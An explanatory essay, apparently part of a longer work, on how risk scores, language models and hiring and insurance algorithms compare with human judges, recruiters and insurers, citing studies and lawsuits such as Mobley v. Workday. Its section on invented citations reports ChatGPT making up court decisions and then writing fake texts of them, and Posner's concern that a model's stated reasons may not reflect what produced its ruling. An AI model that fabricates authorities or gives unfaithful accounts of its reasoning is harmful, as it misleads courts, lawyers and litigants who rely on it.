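Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to estimate what share of judges in one city predicted defendants' behavior less accurately than the city's risk score. When they allowed for every possibility, from all jailed defendants behaving well to all behaving badly, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

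One way around the problem is to compare lenient and strict judges. In many courts a defendant's judge depends on who is on shift, so judges see similar defendants but release different numbers of them. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of those miss a hearing. A strict judge releases 70 of a similar 100, and 10 miss one. A program then picks the 20 people with the highest risk scores from the lenient judge's 90. All 90 were released, so the court knows which of them missed a hearing. If 10 of the 20 did, jailing those 20 would have left 70 people on release and 8 missed hearings, two fewer than under the strict judge.

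Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this method, among others, in their 2018 study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They had records on more than 750,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict missed hearings. Judges had released about 74% of defendants, including nearly half of the 1% whom the model rated riskiest. More than half of the released defendants in that riskiest group missed a hearing.

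The researchers estimated that if the model had released as many people as the judges did, up to 24.7% fewer would have missed a hearing. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed hearings. They also found that the model could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

These two figures depend on the assumption that judges had no good unrecorded reasons for jailing people. If judges did have such reasons, the true gains are smaller. The comparisons between lenient and strict judges rely less on this assumption, and they also favored the model. But all of these results come from a simulation, and no New York judge used the program.

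### When judges override a score

In practice, judges make the final decision, on the theory that they will notice what the score leaves out. Angelova and colleagues tested this theory on 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the program in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and in more than half of those where it recommended detention.

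A judge might override a score because she ranks defendants differently, or only because she is more lenient. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the program at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the program had released the 85% with the lowest scores. They used differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes for defendants who had not been released.

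On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed a hearing or had a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the program, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which defendants to treat as exceptions.

Those six judges are the best evidence in this field for the critics' view that people can use facts a score omits. Both groups of judges made similar use of the facts available to the program. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been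 arrested for a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

A court can't easily identify the better judges in advance, because they had about the same experience and politics as the rest, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. The court would have to track the results of each judge's overrides, just as it would have to track the results of the score.

The judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing itself lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. A judge with more time might find more real exceptions, but she might also be misled more often, since experts in other fields have done worse relative to formulas when they could interview people.

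A recommendation can also influence a judge who learns nothing new from it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, uses a natural experiment to compare bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, the judge can point out that she followed the recommendation.

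### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, the same score that overstated the risk of violence in some other places, in a randomized trial from 2017 to 2019. At a first hearing, the court commissioner decided whether to release the defendant on a signature or demand cash bail. The commissioner saw the score and its recommendation only in randomly chosen cases.

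The score changed some decisions without measurably changing their results. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), defendants with the second-highest score for new crime got a signature bond in 45% of cases when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. Among all defendants, 28% of those whose scores were shown to the commissioner faced new criminal charges or arrests before their cases ended, compared with 27% of those whose scores were not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail and racial disparities did not change measurably either.

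Danser and colleagues think there were two likely reasons. The score did a poor job of separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, and bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if given cash bail. If so, even a perfect forecast would have prevented little misconduct.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used 1,891 cases from the trial to compare the commissioners with the score. They count cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe that for people who got cash bail, but the trial still reveals the difference between its two groups. Because chance formed the groups, both contain about the same share of people who would behave well. Each such person gets either a correct release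 or needless bail, so

needless bail with the score − needless bail without it = correct releases without the score − correct releases with it

If commissioners correctly released 60 of every 100 people without seeing the score and 57 of every 100 when they saw it, they must have imposed needless bail on 3 more people per 100 when they saw it. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind in the actual data.

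Ben-Michael and colleagues also examined what would have happened if bail decisions had followed the score alone. In the group where commissioners didn't see the score, following it would have meant cash bail for 36% of defendants, compared with 25% under the commissioners' decisions. The extra bail would have been largely unnecessary. Judged on violent crime, the commissioners' decisions were better than the score's if unnecessary bail is considered at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrong release. With less weight on unnecessary bail, the results were inconclusive, and no weighting they tried clearly favored the score.

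Llama 3, an early open language model, was also harsher and less accurate than the commissioners when given the same facts. But those facts were only the 12 characteristics behind the score, so the experiment doesn't test whether a language model would take into account a probation officer's note that a defendant was in hospital.

The results from the two places conflict less than they appear to. The mid-Atlantic city built its score from its own cases and kept updating it, while Dane County used a national one. Angelova and colleagues also compared judges and the program at the same release rate, whereas in Dane County the program applied its own stricter cut-off. Part of the program's poor results there came from this cut-off, which the county could have changed. Dyevre (2026) reviews research on such scores in *Man and Machine* and concludes that they have so far had at most modest effects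 on bail and sentencing.

### No vehicles in the park

Much of a judge's work is interpreting rules rather than predicting outcomes. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in 1958. A rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart said that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases. In those cases nobody can deduce the answer from the rule, so the judge has to consider what the rule is for.

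His American critic Lon Fuller replied that a rule's purpose matters even in core cases. Suppose veterans want to put a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it may not be what the rule was meant to keep out. The same may be true of an ambulance on its way to someone who has collapsed. A decision-maker that can't tell an ambulance from a delivery van when applying the rule would be inflexible in the sense the critics mean.

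*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, describes a federal appeals judge who asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful, although the court decided the case on other grounds.

### Stricter than the judges

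In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide an appeal in an invented war-crimes case, with four versions that varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none worked.

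In a second experiment, published in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 federal judges to decide which state's law applied to an invented car accident. They found only weak evidence that the legal rules influenced the answers. According to the Law School's account of his lecture, Posner reported that AI models given this kind of problem applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, while some judges got the law or the facts wrong.

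Posner and Saran nevertheless think GPT-4o may be a worse judge than a human. In a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, they write that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. They add that GPT-4o decided cases as students did, and that few people would want students as judges.

The comparison with students is a weak argument. Students may be unfit to judge for many reasons unrelated to following precedent, such as inexperience with witnesses. The war-crimes case tested whether a defendant's likeable character would sway the decision on a point of law. If the law makes his character irrelevant, a decision that ignores it follows the law. A defendant whom judges dislike would have good reason to prefer the model. The experiment had about eight judges for each version, so it measured their behavior only roughly.

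Neither experiment included a fact like the ambulance, which is relevant because of a rule's purpose, not its wording. Researchers could test whether models recognize such facts with pairs of cases, as they do for common sense, by changing the ambulance into a van and checking whether the ruling changes. Some evidence suggests that models from 2025 would have had trouble with this test. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports on models that took a qualifying exam for the board that hears Polish procurement appeals. They got 72% of the facts right but less than 40% of the legal reasoning, and the examiners said they missed the purpose and context of the law. The best of them, GPT-4.1, wrote judgments that could look professional to a layperson. The strongest models of late 2026 have not taken the exam or been tested with such pairs of cases.

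Posner also objects that a model can give good reasons for a ruling that may not be what led it to that ruling, a problem that better scores would not fix. He acknowledges that judges' opinions also give an "official story" that can differ from their motives, but judges work within a system of appeals and public criticism. For a case that could go either way, he said he wants a human to make the choice "so we can argue about it."

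### Invented citations

In 2023, in a case against the airline Avianca, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has collected cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings since 2025. He had found 2,334 around the world by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Lawfare reports that two US federal judges admitted their staff had used AI to draft orders with invented material. One of the orders contained made-up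 quotations from the defendants.

The number of cases has fallen in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools. He finds many cases late, so part of the decline may disappear as he adds them. For example, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his total at 712 at the end of December 2025, but his current figures imply about 944 cases from before 2026.

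Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so its total leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. The total is also not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write without a problem. Charlotin thinks there are few cases, all things considered.

Checking whether a case exists takes a minute. Other mistakes are harder to catch, as Hicks explains:

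| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | A search of a court database |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Reading the case |
| A later court overturned the case | A service that tracks how courts have treated it |
| The brief gives up a point or drops a good argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes made the last two kinds of mistake. As models stop inventing cases, a larger share of their errors will be ones that only a careful lawyer can find.

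### The most important tasks are the hardest to test

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2023), in *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications*, argue that the uses of AI that would change the legal profession most are generally the hardest to evaluate. A program that sorts requests for advice into areas of law is easy to evaluate, because lawyers can label the same requests and compare. A program that wrote good legal filings would change the profession far more, but it is harder to evaluate because a filing has no single correct version and good lawyers disagree about strategy.

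Researchers tend to test AI on legal tasks that are easy to mark, such as the bar exam. GPT-4 scored high on a simulated bar exam, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that it may have seen similar questions in training, and that exam questions differ from lawyers' daily work. They also cite a review of studies that claimed to predict court rulings. Most of those studies had given the program text from the final judgment, which contained the ruling.

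The examples are from 2023 and today's models are far better, but the argument doesn't depend on how good the models are. If two experienced judges would decide a case differently, there is no agreed correct answer to test a model against. Researchers can still use paired tests, check whether a model gets the record right, and ask experts to rate its work without knowing who wrote it. These methods identify bad judges, human or AI, more easily than good ones.

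### What courts allow in late 2026

Courts generally accept AI as an aid. More than 60% of judges in one survey said they had used AI in their work, according to a Washington Post article that Althouse (2026) quotes. In the same article, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, says that AI instantly produces a chronology of events that would take his clerks up to an hour. He calls it "an extra set of eyes". Such a chronology can be checked against the file. Courts also still use risk scores as one consideration among several, on terms like those in *Loomis*.

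The main restriction on lawyers is that they are responsible for whatever they file. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule requiring filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. It also cites a 2025 study in which research tools made for lawyers gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, so lawyers who use these tools still have to check the results. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports that in June the federal appeals court for the western states suspended lawyers from practicing before it for six months. The appeals court for Texas and its neighbors considered requiring all lawyers to certify how they had used AI but decided against it.

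Courts still refuse to let AI make rulings. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit commented on an interview in which District Judge Rodriguez had described using AI in an election case. The court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026). Panelists at Harvard Law School, including a federal appeals judge, agreed that language models should not have the last word in a dispute.

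Private arbitration is adopting AI faster than the courts are. The American Arbitration Association has developed a platform that uses AI to help resolve disputes more quickly and cheaply, and Posner thinks AI may become established in arbitration before it does in the courts.

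## Hiring

A company that rejects an applicant never learns how well she would have done the job, just as a court never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved on release. More of this information is missing in hiring, because companies reject nearly all applicants. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied a large US company whose recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their CVs. Employers mostly use predictive models at this stage, to choose whom to interview.

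### How a model repeats past choices

Suppose a firm has records on 2,000 applicants:

| University | Applicants | Interviewed | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Other | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |

Before training a model, someone has to choose what it should predict. One common choice is whether recruiters interviewed the applicant. The model then scores the two groups at 10% and 1%, which reflects the recruiters' habits but doesn't measure whether those habits were good. Another common choice is whether the firm hired the applicant, counting everyone without an interview as a failure. The scores are then 2% and 0.1%, although nobody interviewed 990 of the 1,000 applicants in the second group.

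Li and colleagues chose to predict who would be hired among people who had an interview. In the invented firm, this gives 20% for applicants from well-known universities and 10% for the rest. This comparison is fairer, but the 10% comes from only ten people, and the firm may never learn whether it is right. If the firm interviews the applicants with the highest scores, they will all come from well-known universities. Next year's records will then include nobody from elsewhere, so the estimate for those applicants will stay at 10% even if the true figure is 30%.

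In 2018, Reuters described an Amazon tool for rating CVs that marked down those mentioning "women's" teams or clubs. Amazon had trained the tool on about ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The company removed the effect of such words but could not be sure that the tool did not disadvantage women in other ways, and it gave up the project. Li and colleagues mention an audit of another model, in which the two strongest points in an applicant's favor were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. Both may in fact have correlated with success in the past, perhaps because they are signs of a wealthy background.

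### Trying uncertain candidates

Li and colleagues compared two models that started from the same records. The first selects the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The second adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × bonus

The bonus is larger for applicants who are unlike those in the training data. If the model had only one input, x, the bonus would be

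bonus = |x − average x| / √(sum of (x − average x)² over earlier cases)

An unusual applicant makes the numerator larger. Each new interview adds to the denominator, so the bonus shrinks as the firm learns. The factor of 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval, so the score is roughly the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data.

A simpler version for the invented firm adds a margin of error to each group's hiring rate:

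- well-known universities: 20% + 8% = 28%
- other universities: 10% + 19% = 29%

The second model therefore picks someone from the second group, even though its best estimate for that group is lower. Suppose it keeps doing so until the firm has interviewed 100 applicants from that group. If the firm has hired only 10 of them, the optimistic score drops to 16% and the model goes back to picking applicants from the well-known universities. If the firm has hired 30, it has found good applicants whom it used to reject.

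The real data covered 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The researchers trained both models on the applicants from before 2018 whom the firm had interviewed. The models then chose from 39,947 later applicants, picking as many as the recruiters had. The researchers updated the models after every 100 applicants.

| Among those selected for interview | Recruiters | Model that follows past data | Model that explores |
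|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired, or would have been | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models picked far more people whom the firm would hire than the recruiters did. The exploring model did slightly worse on this measure because it picked some people it had less data on. It more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those picked, while the model that followed past data cut that share by more than half.

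The two models' figures in the last row are estimates, because recruiters had rejected many of the applicants the models chose. Li and colleagues inferred how those applicants would have done from the results of interviewed applicants with similar CVs. The estimates would be too high if recruiters had rejected people for good reasons missing from the data, but the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the models did not. The firm also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those selected by strict recruiters did no better than those selected by lenient ones. If recruiters were good at identifying strong applicants, the strict ones' choices should have done better.

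The study has two larger limits. First, it measures quality by whether the firm hired someone, so a model could do well by predicting the interviewers' prejudices. Performance ratings existed for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period, too few to train a model on. The ratings and promotions that the researchers had gave no sign that recruiters had accepted a lower hiring rate to find better workers. Second, the firm never used the exploring model. The researchers could update it only with applicants whom recruiters had also chosen. If the model selected 50 theater graduates and recruiters had chosen only 5 of them, for example, it could learn only from those 5.

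Removing race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's inputs lowered the Black and Hispanic share from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and reduced quality slightly. It also raised the Asian share from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants were the largest group, so their race had made them less unusual in the model's data. Without that input, the model gave them larger exploration bonuses for their less common degrees and jobs.

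These results count against the claim that a program that learns from data is limited to past patterns. The claim fits the first model well. The second also learns only from data, but its choices determine what data it gets next. In Pearl's terms, interviewing someone is an intervention, and it can reveal things that years of watching recruiters would not. The model needs no theory of why a theater graduate might make a good consultant. In an extension with simulated data, Li and colleagues found that exploring also helped a model adapt when the quality of different kinds of applicant changed over time.

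Exploration suits hiring because a bad guess usually wastes only an interview. A court can't release people it believes to be dangerous just to test that belief, and a hospital can't send asthmatic patients with pneumonia home just to collect missing data.

### Managers who overrule a test

Recruiters who spend half a minute on a CV may choose badly because they see so little. Hiring managers can meet applicants, so they are more likely to notice what a score leaves out. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied how managers used their discretion at 15 companies employing low-skilled service workers.

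The companies had introduced a job test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule the rating. The companies' 131 locations began using the test at different times, according to an early version of *Discretion in Hiring*, so the researchers could compare locations that already had it with those that did not. People often leave these jobs within months, but new workers stayed about 15% longer with the test in use, as the recruitment news site ERE reported in *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*.

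The researchers then compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from. Those who appeared to overrule the test more often, for example by hiring someone rated yellow when someone rated green was available, made worse hires on average. If they had mostly been acting on insight, their hires should have been better. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

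Some of these exceptions may only look like overrides, as when the green applicant had already taken another job. The result is also an average, so some managers may make few exceptions and make them well, like the six judges who beat their city's risk score. The jobs were simple and had high turnover. A manager choosing a research director may learn much more from meeting the candidates.

### Interviews conducted by AI

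An employer can also use AI to gather information and leave the decision to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits staff for other firms, using 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed a first check were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask its own follow-up questions. Everyone then took a standardized test, and a human recruiter made the decision.

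Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that 9.73% of applicants in the AI-interview group received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human-interview group, an increase of 12%. The share of applicants who started work was 18% higher, and the share still employed after a month was 17% higher. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be worse.

Part of the last two increases reflects the larger number of offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to still be there a month later. This smaller figure is the better evidence that the interviews helped recruiters choose well, since lowering their standards would normally have made the average hire worse. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired were no less productive.

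The AI interviews covered more topics and varied less from one to the next, which probably explains much of the benefit. Human interviewers also do better when they keep to a structure. In the experiment, however, recruiters also judged the interviews they conducted, whereas nobody who judged an AI interview had taken part in it. Some of the gain might therefore come from separating the two jobs, which a firm could do without AI. The experiment could have measured this by adding a group in which one recruiter interviewed and another decided.

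Applicants rated AI and recruiter interviews about equally, though they found the AI less natural. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30%. Given a choice, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a recruiter. A later analysis, summarized in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, found that offering the choice helped highly skilled applicants and put less experienced ones at a disadvantage.

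About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the interviews had technical faults. Recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The partner firm had no say in the analysis, but Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended. He told Chicago Booth that the current technology probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best.

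### Language models that read applications

An employer with no hiring records can now give a language model a job description and a stack of CVs and ask for a ranking. The model can't copy that firm's past decisions, but it may have learned other people's habits from its training text.

Researchers usually test for bias by changing only the name on a CV, which should not affect the result. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that measure how closely a CV matches a job description. These models favored names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and names associated with women in only 11%. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested leading chat models by asking them whom to interview. When the prompt included realistic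 details about the company, these models, by contrast, favored Black and female applicants, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Prompts telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably prevent this.

So an employer can't assume that a model is free of bias, or guess whom the bias will hurt. The employer can run the test itself with its own prompt and job descriptions, which is much easier than testing a recruiter. Passing would show only that names don't affect the model's results, not that it picks good candidates, since a program that ranked CVs by length would also pass.

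Language models also tend to favor their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who polished their CVs with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote theirs unaided. Simple countermeasures cut the bias by more than half.

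When enough applicants write with AI, good writing no longer helps employers identify good workers. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied cover letters on the site Freelancer.com. Before language models became common, a letter tailored to the job took effort and was a sign of a good worker, but afterwards it no longer was. Galdin and Silbert, who wrote the paper, estimate that in a market without this signal, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. AI-written CVs can also contain claims that the applicant's history doesn't support. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, cites experiments by Takano in which stricter prompts and human checks each removed some of these claims but missed subtle ones.

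Employers can try to replace the lost information with an AI interview. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) reports two field experiments on a recruitment platform. The final interviewers were humans who did not know how each candidate had been shortlisted. Candidates shortlisted with the help of an AI interview passed the final interview more often than those shortlisted from CVs alone, by 17.5 percentage points in one comparison and 20 in the other. The experiments were too small to measure the benefit precisely. The first estimate is compatible with a benefit of anywhere from about 1 to 34 points, and the second with no benefit.

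Three-quarters of the people invited to an AI interview did not complete it. Aka and Palikot think those who did were mainly more eager for a job, because they were not clearly the ones likely to interview best. An AI interview costs the employer almost nothing, so the employer can require every applicant to spend time on one.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may decide who is responsible when hiring software rejects applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time. He says one of those jobs matched the contract work he was already doing for the company that rejected him. Another time, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. He alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data and that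 applicants could not advance without getting past them.

Workday replied that it only sells software. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defense at this early stage of the case, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She wrote that if employers delegate rejecting applicants to another company, that company can be liable as their agent, whether it uses people or software. She asked Workday's lawyers to imagine a vendor whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor was.

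She dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she found his account plausible because of the number and speed of the rejections and the alleged bias in the training data.

Those facts are weaker evidence that AI made the decisions. If every employer rejected 95% of applicants at the first stage, like the company Li and colleagues studied, an average applicant would have about a 0.6% chance of 100 rejections in a row (0.95<sup>100</sup>). But that calculation assumes the outcomes are independent, and a CV that puts off one employer will often put off the next. A rejection at night suggests that no person made the decision, but it doesn't show that AI did, because a fixed rule,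 such as one requiring a certain license, works just as fast.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim, a step for which Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 have joined. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

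On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse permission for nationwide class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined, and that each employer turns on and configures the features and decides whom to reject. Workday adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. That comparison proves little by itself, since most applicants anywhere get a rejection or no answer. It would be useful to compare how often older and younger applicants advanced, with and without the feature, but Workday says the data handed over in the case does not include age.

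More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software. A fault in a widely used model could lead many employers to reject the same person, whereas a prejudiced recruiter can keep them out of only one company. It is still undecided whether anything like this happened to Mobley, and the court will hear Workday's two requests on March 9, 2027.

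## Insurance

Before selling a policy, an insurer relies on forecasts to estimate what customers like the applicant will cost. It also relies on them later, to decide whether the policy covers a particular customer's request for payment. Past data suits the first task much better than the second.

### One average, two uses

Suppose a health insurer covers 100 patients who need nursing care after breaking a hip, at $500 a day.

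| Patients | Days each one needs | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 |
| 20 | 40 | 800 |
| All 100 | 19 on average | 1,900 |

If the insurer sets its prices to cover $9,500 per patient (19 × $500), it collects exactly what the care costs. The figure is wrong for every patient, since nobody needs 19 days, but the errors cancel because half the patients cost $4,500 less and the other half cost $4,500 more on average.

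If the insurer stops paying after day 19, the errors no longer cancel, because a patient who goes home after 10 days can't give the other 9 to someone else. Thirty patients lose one day of care and twenty lose 21 days. The insurer pays for 1,450 days instead of 1,900 and saves $225,000. The average is exactly right, so a better estimate of it would not help the half of patients for whom the rule is wrong.

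The average is also a poor forecast for the people the rule affects. Anyone who still needs care after day 19 belongs to one of the slower groups, and those patients need 28 days on average. A nurse who examined them could tell who needs one more day and who needs three more weeks. The insurer could sensibly use the average to decide when to send the nurse.

### Credit scores and car insurance

A driver's premium has little effect on whether he crashes, so an insurer can set prices from a forecast alone. A factor can improve that forecast without causing any accidents. Credit history is the most disputed such factor in the United States. Most states let car insurers use it, but California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not.

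In 2007, the US Federal Trade Commission found that drivers with lower credit-based insurance scores made more claims and cost insurers more, even after it accounted for the other factors insurers use. It could not establish why. People who are careful with money may also drive carefully, or people who are short of money may be more likely to claim for a dent instead of paying for the repair themselves.

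Insurers say that competition forces them to use whatever predicts costs. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of drivers who cost $400 and $800 a year, and charges them all $600. The cheaper drivers are subsidizing the others by $200 each. If a rival uses credit scores to identify the cheaper drivers and offers them $450, they will leave. The first insurer then has only the $800 drivers, who are paying $600, an outcome economists call adverse selection.

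An insurer that gives up credit scores on its own could lose the drivers who cost less to insure to rivals that still use the scores. This is a good reason for one company not to act alone, but a weaker objection to a law that binds every company, because no rival could then use the scores to attract those drivers. They would still pay more than they cost to insure, but few could drop their insurance, since nearly every state requires it. The objection is stronger for life insurance, which healthy people can choose not to buy.

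Critics reply that a driver can't lower a credit-based price by driving better. Such a price can rise because the driver fell ill and missed a few payments. A price based on mileage gives people a reason to drive less. Critics also say that credit scores act as a proxy for race. The Commission found that using the scores raised the predicted costs of Black drivers by about 10% on average and those of Hispanic drivers by about 4%. But the scores also predicted claims within each racial group, and only about one percentage point of the 10% increase for Black drivers came from the scores acting as a proxy for race.

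That result suggests that the scores help predict risk and also make insurance more expensive for Black drivers, so both sides can cite it. Critics objected, however, that insurers had supplied the data. Making the model more accurate would not settle the moral question of whether accurate prices are acceptable when they raise costs for Black drivers.

Because nobody knows why credit scores predict insurance claims, nobody can tell when they will stop doing so. During the covid-19 pandemic, a federal relief law limited how lenders could report missed payments. Washington State's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, argued that this had made the scores unreliable and tried to impose a multi-year ban on their use. In 2022 a judge ruled that he had exceeded his authority.

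### Colorado's test for unfair discrimination

Colorado passed a law on such factors, SB 21-169, in 2021. It covers outside data about consumers, such as credit scores, shopping habits and education, and any algorithm that uses them. An insurer discriminates unfairly under this law if three things are true:

- The data or algorithm correlates with race, sex, disability or another protected trait.
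- Its use leads to disproportionately bad outcomes for people with that trait.
- The disadvantage is greater than the link with the insurer's losses and costs can reasonably justify.

The law doesn't require a pricing factor to cause claims. Using a credit score that raised prices for Black drivers could be legal if the increase matched their higher expected costs.

The state's insurance regulator is implementing the law one type of insurance at a time. Since November 2023, a rule has required life insurers to keep an inventory of their models, put senior managers in charge of them and document how they check for discrimination. The regulator extended this rule to car and health insurers in October 2025.

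How to measure discrimination has been harder to settle. In 2023 the regulator published a draft testing rule for life insurance, which was still a draft in late 2025. Life insurers generally don't record applicants' race, so the draft would require them to estimate it from names and addresses. They would then compare approval rates, adjusting for factors such as age and tobacco use. If the approval rate for Black applicants, for example, was at least five percentage points below the rate for white applicants, and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance, the insurer would have to find out which outside data contributed to it. A similar test would apply to price differences of 5% or more.

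The threshold makes the rule workable but doesn't match the law exactly. A four-point gap would trigger no further tests even if the insurer's costs didn't justify it. Errors in guessing people's race could also hide or exaggerate a gap.

### nH Predict

The best-known dispute over claims concerns Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare. In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth over a program called nH Predict. Most of what the public has heard about the program comes from the lawsuit's allegations.

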